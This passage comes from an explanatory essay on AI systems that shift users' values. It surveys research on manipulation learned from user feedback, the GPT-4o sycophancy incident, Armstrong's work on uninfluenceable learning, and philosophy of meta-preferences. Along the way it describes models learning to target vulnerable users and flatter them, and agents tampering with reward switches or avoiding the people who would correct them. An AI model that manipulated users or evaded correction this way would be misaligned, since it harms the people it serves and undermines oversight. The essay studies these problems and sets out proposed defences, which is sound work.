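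In another task, which was closer to a′, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic because every user enjoys the harmful choice. But in a task modelled on therapy, the model learned to single out vulnerable users even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement.

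Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Using other language models to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped somewhat, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The experiments used only simulated users, so they show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it happens with real people.

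A milder case occurred in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thought that several changes together caused the problem and that the ratings had probably amplified it. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

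*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people gave their conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. Users gave more favourable ratings to conversations that had the potential to disempower them, for example by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The study couldn't compare these ratings with those the same users would have given a better answer. When such distortion had apparently occurred, ratings were still above average for distorted beliefs but well below average for distorted value judgements and actions.

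The researchers often identified these cases by signs of regret, so low ratings were to be expected and are weak evidence that people object once an AI has changed their values. Someone whose values had changed without regret would have been harder to find, and might well have given a thumbs-up.

### Sealed envelopes

A robot can't steer a choice that the person has already made. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. Suppose we tell a robot to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and put in the envelope an hour ago. If the robot obeys properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable. If we instead tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope contains an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the robot can write one itself and put it in the envelope.

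Learning from what people did before the robot influenced them is like using the older envelope. But for choices about manipulation, the further back the robot looks, the less people knew about a′. Last year's behaviour may show that someone liked staples, but it won't include an informed choice between KEEP and CHANGE. To get one, somebody other than the robot would have to explain a′ and record the person's choice before the robot arrived.

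Such an answer can also go out of date. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift over time, an AI should follow some of the shifts and may ignore others. For example, the AI should take people's later decisions into account if they reflect better-formed preferences. To tell such changes from the rest, we need to know what caused them, and the answer in a sealed envelope doesn't include that information.

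Armstrong and colleagues also propose a counterfactual version, in which the robot maximises the reward function that somebody would have put in the envelope if nobody had switched the robot on. The robot can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the message would otherwise have been. They show that this kind of construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and the robot maximises whatever reward function it would have learned by following that policy.

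The designers' choice of default can determine the answer. On the grid, the comparison agent's default was to go to the mother, so her word counted as correct. If the default had been to go to the father, medicine would have been the right career in the run where the parents disagreed. For the two buttons, "never switched on" would be a poor default, because the person might then never have heard of a′ or seen the buttons. A better default might be to show a fixed notice, wait a day and do nothing else. The robot would then gain nothing from a slanted notice, because the button that counts is the one the person would have pressed after the fixed notice.

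Everitt and colleagues think this approach has one clear advantage over learning a fixed reward function directly. The designers don't have to specify how feedback relates to true values, because the robot can learn to predict what a person would have said, provided that people respond to influences in the same way in the real and imagined cases. One drawback they describe is that the robot may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default. For instance, if someone has a year of good experience with the robot, decides they want to change, and presses CHANGE, the press may have no effect. Another is that the robot still has an incentive to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate people to get it.

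Letting people correct the robot brings back the problem of steering. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". People would benefit from a button they could press again next month if they found they had chosen badly, but it would be hard to protect that button from the robot's influence.

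As a compromise, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that plans by its current rewards as though no one will ever correct them. Their example is a robot that should collect diamonds but is programmed to get rewards for rocks. A person corrects the program if the robot walks past them, and the robot can also reach switches that change its rewards. A standard agent uses the switches to make both objects rewarding and collects them all. An agent that plans by its current rewards but foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the person and keeps collecting rocks. The suggested agent has no reason to avoid the person or touch the switches, so the person corrects it and it collects diamonds.

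They propose that a robot could treat its whole learning process this way. It would learn by an uninfluenceable method, but plan as though nobody would ever replace that method. People could then correct a badly chosen default, and the robot would have no reason to prevent or cause the correction.

This works only if the thing people correct affects the world solely through what the robot does. A setting in the robot's program may meet this condition, but a person's values don't, because people act on them too. So even a robot that is certain it should serve θ could gain by changing the person, and protecting the learning process wouldn't prevent that.

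People could also judge a predicted change in their values before it happens. A system would predict how a person's preferences would develop under the robot's influence, and the person would review the prediction. They could then reject a feed that would probably radicalise them without watching any of it. The prediction requires data on how people change, which can be hard to obtain, and training slows down if people have to review every update. The person also relies on a description of their future self, which someone other than the robot should write.

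Judging in advance also favours the values that people already have. Someone may love an unfamiliar dish that they would have turned down from its description. But with a′, people can't try the new values before deciding, because anyone who tries them already holds them.

### Permission to change someone

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to methods that only try to prevent a system from changing people, because some users welcome the changes. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to like mushrooms would help him, even though it caused the change. Ashton and Franklin argue that analysing causes can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so the system has to learn what people want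 to want.

Ashton and Franklin also think people have preferences about how their tastes change. Someone may be happy to develop a taste through their own reading but object if an outside party deliberately produces the same taste. Ashton and Franklin count the second case as manipulation even if the person knows what is happening and how it works.

They propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it. They compare this with film ratings, which warn viewers about content before they watch. The recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about them. If it inferred from a user's viewing that they love 1970s musicals, the user could say this was wrong, and the recommender would treat that viewing as an anomaly instead of a new taste.

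Ashton and Franklin admit that this wouldn't end manipulation. A recommender could set out to change people's meta-preferences and then change their tastes with their full consent. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. A chronic illness, though, might change that wish. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

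The stability of what someone deeply wants may not offer much protection, because the robot only needs to change one answer on one occasion. The slanted notice did this without altering which values anyone wanted served. A request for consent is also a notice, and its wording can be slanted too. If the recommender can show something only after people agree, and its training rewards it for what they then watch, the training will favour wordings that get people to agree.

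Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* sets limits on an AI from outside the conversation. The AI may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences. A policy must not create lasting conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals and deeper values, and it must not make their factual beliefs less accurate. The person should endorse the result when they look back on it. When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. The fifth constraint, bounded influence, limits how far the AI may change the person's preferences.

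The designers impose these constraints and the person never chooses them, so they aren't revealed meta-preferences. One advantage is that a robot can't loosen them by persuading the person to press a different button.

Most of the constraints would do little to stop a′. If it changed a person's wants, goals and values together, they would have no inner conflict. They needn't believe anything false, and looking back they would be glad of the paperclips. The main obstacle is bounded influence, which compares the robot's policy with a baseline, such as minimal intervention:

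Δ(t) = d(average θ at time t under the robot's policy, average θ at time t under the baseline).

Here d measures the distance between the two averages. Δ must stay below one limit at every step, and its running total must stay below another. If d is the plain difference and the baseline leaves the person at θ = 0.4, a limit of 0.1 rules out a′, which would move θ by 0.6.

Small changes can still matter. Moving θ from 0.4 to 0.45 changes the robot's best batch from 90 staples to 50 of each. The formula also misses some large changes because it compares averages. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to move θ up to 0.7 or down to 0.1, the average is still 0.4, so Δ is zero and the constraint detects no influence. The same flaw let the chess player swap its rewards. Averaging each possible outcome's distance from the baseline would fix it.

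The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran accept that it depends on the setting, and that for an educational AI the right comparison might be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already heading for harm, as in addiction. An unwilling addict may want a larger change than the limit allows, and the limit would then keep them as they are. The designers could let people waive the limit by consenting to a larger change, but the robot would then have a reason to obtain that consent.

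## Why should a preference about preferences outrank the preference itself?

Suppose the person understood a′, nobody slanted the notice, and they sincerely pressed KEEP because they want the robot to serve θ. The robot has then learned what this person wants to want. But after a′ the same person would want paperclips just as sincerely, and might be glad to want them. Sincerity alone therefore doesn't explain why the earlier choice should take priority.

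### Whose craving is it?

The usual answer comes from Frankfurt's distinction between first- and second-order desires. He compares three people with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates the addiction, fights it and always loses. The wanton addict may also feel torn but doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with the craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

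All three addicts take the drug, so an observer can't tell them apart by that behavior. Frankfurt thinks they differ in how they relate to the craving. The unwilling addict sides with the desire to refrain and so makes it more fully their own than the craving, which philosophers call identification. This explains how the addict can sensibly complain that the craving forces them to act against their will, even though the craving is also theirs.

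On this view, someone who presses KEEP identifies with θ before a′ can change it. A robot that then served θ′ would be like a friend who brings drugs to an unwilling addict because the addict keeps asking for them.

Amartya Sen's version allows finer distinctions, because people can rank their rankings of outcomes, for instance by how moral it would be to act on each. Someone might place a selfish ranking below a generous one and above a cruel one. They could also sort the same rankings by how pleasant each would be to live with, and get a different order. So even when someone has a complete ranking of rankings, we can still ask why that one should count.

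The economist David George used second-order preferences to criticise markets for what he called "preference pollution". A company that gives people a craving for its snacks earns money when they satisfy it, but pays nothing for creating a craving they would rather not have. A factory can likewise profit without paying for its smoke. The sales figures show only satisfied customers, much as the robot's score after a′ shows only 90 welcome paperclips. George's criticism is persuasive if the wish not to have the craving deserves more weight than the craving, and Frankfurt's argument is supposed to establish that it does.

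### Only another desire

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order desire is just another desire. If someone wants a drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to prevail, they have three competing desires instead of two. Watson asks why the third should settle the conflict. A person could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton addict is to the craving.

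A third-order desire could support the second-order one, but it would need support in turn, and so on without end. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that people can end it by committing decisively to a desire, which leaves no question to settle at higher levels. Watson finds this arbitrary because stopping at a level doesn't explain why that level has authority.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later relied instead on satisfaction, meaning that a person feels no "restlessness or resistance" towards what moves them. Satisfaction stops the regress because it isn't a further desire, but a thorough manipulator can produce it. Someone who loves paperclips after a′ and feels no unease about it passes the test as easily as someone who has always loved staples.

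Michael Bratman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, asks whether people's motives conform to their policies. This test works for the party smoker, whose policy of not smoking applies at ten o'clock as well as at eight. It helps less with a′, because a year later the paperclip lover will have policies about paperclips.

Watson's solution is to distinguish valuing from desiring. A person's values are the principles and ends they would defend as part of a good life when calm and honest with themselves. People usually form these values by asking what is worth doing, and only afterwards ask which desires they should act on. The unwilling addict wishes to be rid of the craving because they judge that the drug isn't worth taking. The wish is a sign of what the addict values, but it has no special status just because it is second-order.

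This also provides a stopping point. People can reject some of their values only by relying on others, so they can't reject all of them at once.

Watson notices that a desire can temporarily colour someone's judgement. While the desire lasts, they think its object is worth pursuing, but they think otherwise before and afterwards. This describes the smoker's craving, which is gone by morning, but not a permanent a′, after which even the person's calm judgement favours paperclips.

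*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of reply to the regress. Structural replies, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, appeal to how a person's attitudes fit together. Procedural replies, such as those of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, appeal to how the person came to have them. If a′ changes desires, second-order desires and policies together, we can tell that something went wrong only from their history. But then θ deserves priority because of how the person acquired it, and the number of levels at which they endorse it adds little.

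Sometimes the second-order preference is the one that should change. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that someone whose first- and second-order preferences conflict can revise the second-order one, and that this may be the more rational choice. Consider a gay man who grew up among people who condemned homosexuality and who wishes he weren't attracted to men. This second-order wish may be sincere and long-standing, but most people would now hope that he loses the shame and keeps the attraction. A robot that always obeyed second-order preferences would instead help him try to lose the attraction.

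### The second-largest slice

Armstrong needed a rule that an AI could apply. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, from 2016, the AI starts with the preferences that people's behaviour reveals and corrects them for bias. Something counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it one. Armstrong allows three levels of meta-preference, and a higher level always overrides a lower one. He would have liked to weigh the levels against each other but didn't see how, so he assumed this order.

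One attraction of giving meta-preferences priority is that designers don't need a complete list of human errors. The AI treats a person's prejudice as a bias if they wish they weren't prejudiced, but it doesn't treat putting off a tax return as a bias if the person is content to be a procrastinator.

Armstrong tests the idea with choices of dessert. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser can have apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. The waitress then says there is also cherry, and he replies that in that case he'll have blueberry. Most people would rather their choice between two things not depend on a third that they don't take.

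A guest might take the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, the guest takes the medium one. If somebody else has already taken the large slice, the guest takes the small one, because the medium one is now the largest. The presence of the large slice reverses the guest's choice between the other two, just as the cherry pie did for Morgenbesser. A robot that enforces the guest's wish for consistency will therefore classify the guest's politeness as a bias.

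Armstrong thinks the wish for consistency should give way to politeness in this case. His model allows this if the guest has a preference, one level further up, for the polite choice over consistency. That works for guests who have thought about such exceptions. A guest who likes consistency in general but has never considered cake has no such preference, so the model puts consistency first. The model is therefore most likely to go wrong with people who haven't reflected much, and presumably most people haven't reflected much on choices like this one.

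The guest was probably never inconsistent, because to a polite person, taking the medium slice while a larger one remains is a different act from taking the biggest slice on the plate. But the robot can work this out only if it knows that politeness is a good reason to change one's choice and that cherry pie becoming available usually isn't. As Watson would expect, the reasons behind the preferences settle the case more directly than their levels do.

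### Weighing the levels

By 2019 Armstrong had published a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into one reward function, in which meta-preferences no longer automatically override the preferences below them. Each preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it, and meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. A vague wish to meet some formal standard therefore needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person. Meta-preferences can also change how the AI combines preferences, but only through a starting procedure that the designers choose, because otherwise a preference could raise its own weight.

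Suppose the guest's wish to be polite has a weight of 5 and the wish for more cake a weight of 2. If a mild preference for consistency reduces the first weight by a fifth, to 4, politeness still outweighs cake, and the guest no longer needs an opinion about exceptions.

The weighted rule works less well for the unwilling addict. If the craving has a weight of 10 and the wish to stay healthy a weight of 4, the addict's disapproval must cut the craving's weight by more than 60 per cent before the wish for health outweighs it. Weights based on how intensely people feel things would favour cravings, because overpowering intensity is a large part of what makes someone an addict. Armstrong's earlier rule protected the addict but misjudged the guest, and the weighted rule can do the reverse. In *A theory of human values*, he accepts that the weight a meta-preference needs to seriously change the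 procedure is somewhat arbitrary. He aims for an adequate result and doubts that an optimal one exists.

In the comments on that post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, raised a different worry, that many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences". He would be less concerned if the AI followed those of someone like William MacAskill, who works out his values by doing philosophy. Armstrong replied that in the bad cases he would give the ordinary preferences more weight than the meta-preferences, and that he was working on the problem of meta-preferences that people hold confidently but in ignorance.

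Armstrong has elsewhere described a religious believer of this kind, who wants to go on believing and avoids sceptical arguments, but is sure that their god would protect them from doubt if they looked into the matter. The believer says no when asked whether they want to doubt their god, but yes when asked whether they want to learn the truth. They would press KEEP without hesitation, though partly because of what they predict they would find, and they may be wrong.

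Giving such a meta-preference less weight seems reasonable, but someone other than the person who holds it has to recognise that it is bad. This departs from the 2016 model, in which only people's own endorsement could make something a bias. Wei Dai's worry led him to think that, on some views of ethics, avoiding a terrible outcome would require "metaphilosophical paternalism", in which the AI wouldn't simply follow each person's own way of working out their values.

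### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, approach the problem without assuming any levels. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move the world from state to state and earn rewards. In their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, an action can also change the person. The rule for what happens next becomes

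T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action. Each θ has its own reward function, R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), which can score any event, including events that happen while the person holds different values. Someone who is sober can therefore score what happens to them when they are drunk, and the other way round.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI decides at every step whether to show Bob conspiracy videos. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and not showing them returns him to his original values. Original Bob scores each exposure at −100 and converted Bob scores each one at +100, including exposures that would happen while he holds the other set of values. No policy is best by both sets of values, and Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

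They compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue in situations like this.

| Objective | How it scores what happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the values the person holds at each moment | Converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | By the values the person ends up with | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
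| Initial reward | By the values the person starts with | If Bob starts out converted, keeps him that way |
| Natural shifts reward | By the values the person would have had at each moment without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the values held at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI nothing useful to do |
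| Myopic reward | By current values, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which set that is |
| ParetoUD | By every set of values the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

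A recommendation system that learns from clicks roughly maximises real-time reward. Three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is already higher than the score for leaving Bob alone. Final reward is a worse measure because it leaves out his original objection.

Going by a person's initial values can fail, though it looks safer in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. An assistant that serves his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there. It will do the same under natural shifts reward, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

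Another of their examples shows why a better formula may not help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once it does, she has more energy and wants nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her scores and Bob's can be exactly the same, so a rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people will side with original Bob, who wants the AI to leave him alone, and with energetic Diana, who wants the nudges.

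Mindermann and Armstrong showed that a robot needs a normative assumption to infer reward from behaviour. In Bob's case, the robot knows every reward function and how each action changes him, but it still needs another assumption to choose between those functions.

### Scoring a change of values

Bob's scores are about videos, so they reflect his attitude to conversion only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues mention that the reward functions could also score the change from one reward function to another, which would make meta-preferences explicit. They leave this idea for others to develop, but it is easy to try in Bob's case.

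Add a second term to each Bob's score:

R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) + m(θₜ, θₜ₊₁; θ).

The new term, m, measures how much someone with values θ likes or dislikes a change from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. Suppose original Bob scores his conversion at −1,000 and a return to his old values at +1,000, and converted Bob gives the opposite scores. To keep the sums simple, leaving Bob alone scores 0 when it doesn't change his values. Suppose also that the AI starts with original Bob and shows him the videos at every step.

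| Whose values do the scoring | 3 exposures without m | 3 exposures with m | 30 exposures with m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever Bob exists at each moment | 100 | −900 | 1,800 |
| Original Bob | −300 | −1,300 | −4,000 |
| Converted Bob | 300 | 1,300 | 4,000 |

With the new term, a robot that maximises real-time reward won't convert Bob for the sake of three exposures, but for 13 or more, conversion again yields more reward. Original Bob could prevent this by scoring his conversion at −1,000,000, but converted Bob could then inflate his own scores. Carroll and colleagues describe a contest of this kind over the scores for the videos, which would never reach a stable outcome, and compare it to strategic voting.

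The two Bobs are now further apart than before. Each approves of his own values, so their disagreement about the videos has become a disagreement about the conversion, and each Bob takes the same side as before. Adding another term to score changes in m would give them one more thing to disagree about, which is Watson's regress in numerical form.

Scoring changes in values does help in Diana's case. Suppose that while tired she scores a nudge at −100 but would like to become her energetic self, and scores that change at +300. One nudge is then worth +200 in total by her tired values. Her energetic self also prefers the nudge to inaction, so even the cautious ParetoUD objective permits it. The unwilling addict, who would welcome a life without the craving, could benefit in the same way.

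A preference about preferences can outrank the preference itself when the person's present self would welcome the change in preference and their later self would endorse it. When each self prefers to stay as it is, the AI needs some other reason to favour one of them.

### Earlier, better informed or uninfluenced

One option is to favour the earlier self by treating KEEP as final. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, although he would have come to question them. Many people are glad to have lost values they once held, such as a prejudice they grew up with. At 18 they might have sincerely pressed KEEP, and they would now be grateful to anyone who had ignored it.

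The rule's outcome also depends heavily on when the robot arrives. If someone else has already converted Bob to conspiracy theories, the earliest values the robot can observe are those of a conspiracy theorist. Looking further back is also a problem, because hardly anyone wants to live by the values they had at five.

Perhaps the better-informed self should decide. Murphy (1999) quotes a version of this idea from the philosopher Peter Railton, who takes a person's good to be what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information and reasoned without mistakes. The informed self acts as an adviser, so it doesn't need to share the actual person's tastes. This view deals well with prejudices that rest on false beliefs, and with the believer who is wrong about where the sceptical arguments lead.

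It is harder to say what the adviser must know. Murphy notes that Railton and Henry Sidgwick appeal to full or perfect information, while Richard Brandt includes only established facts. If vivid acquaintance counts, a heroin addict knows more about heroin than someone who has never touched it, but that seems a poor reason to let the craving decide. Counting only accurate beliefs would disqualify Bob for his conspiracy theories, but not the paperclip lover, who needn't believe anything false. Carroll and colleagues also point out that nobody can reach the ideal state. The robot would have to predict what a perfectly informed person would want, and nobody could check the prediction by asking such a person.

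The remaining candidate is the uninfluenced self, the one who would have existed if the robot had done nothing. This standard easily excludes a devotion to paperclips, because people don't normally develop one unaided. But parents, friends and advertisers influence people too. If Bob's brother was going to convert him to a conspiracy theory next month anyway, the standard counts the conversion as Bob's natural development and requires the robot to serve his new preferences from then on.

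The rule also excludes influences that people are grateful for. Someone might come to love music because an AI tutor taught them patiently for years. They wouldn't love music without the tutor, so that preference doesn't count under the rule. We could exclude only illegitimate influences, but then we would have to separate teaching from manipulation, and Armstrong came to doubt that anyone can do this without already relying on human values.

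The party smoker example is persuasive partly because all three rules favour the same self. The smoker at eight o'clock comes before the smoker at ten, is sober, and is at least as well informed. With a′, the person who presses KEEP also comes first and is less influenced by the robot, but may know much less about what life with θ′ would be like.

### Choosing for a changed self

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some of this ignorance is unavoidable. Suppose you could become a vampire. Your friends who have done it tell you that they love it and that you can't understand what it's like until you try. Their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether you should become one, because the change itself may be what makes them enjoy it. Paul thinks having a first child can be similar. People can't fully know beforehand what it will be like for them, and it may change what they care about, so they can't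 simply compare the two lives by their present preferences.

She suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, including who they would become. Someone may then reasonably press CHANGE out of curiosity, without thinking that θ′ is better than θ, and someone else may press KEEP because they don't care to find out. Neither choice shows that the chosen values are better. If the robot should respect the choice anyway, it is because people have some right to decide what happens to them, much as patients may refuse an operation for reasons their doctor thinks are poor. This right seems a better basis for respecting KEEP than the claim that higher-order preferences are more accurate, but it has limits, since a person who presses KEEP at 20 is also deciding for who they will be at 60.

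Richard Pettigrew gives the other selves a say. He proposes that someone facing such a choice should treat their past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and maximise a weighted average of what each of them values. For Bob, let w be the weight on his original values and 1 − w the weight on his converted ones. Without the extra term for conversion, three exposures are worth

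−300w + 300(1 − w) = 300 − 600w,

so the AI should show him the videos if w is below one half.

Pettigrew leaves people largely free to choose their weights, which may be right for someone deciding whether to become a parent. But a robot that can change people creates two further difficulties. First, if converted Bob is ten times as enthusiastic and scores each exposure at +1,000, his original values need more than 91 per cent of the weight to protect him, so the robot has a reason to make people more enthusiastic. Second, the calculation assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale, which Carroll and colleagues note is disputed even for one person at different times. Giving less weight to selves that the robot has created would help, but that reintroduces the rule about influence.

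Some researchers would rather the robot's conduct not depend on which self is right. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences change too much to be the target for a general assistant. They think such an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on.

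A standard of this kind could forbid an assistant from drugging its users or wearing down their judgement, even if they would be grateful afterwards. That would protect Bob without anyone having to prove his original values are better. People would still have to agree on what a good assistant does when Bob asks to see the videos, knowing exactly what they will do to him.
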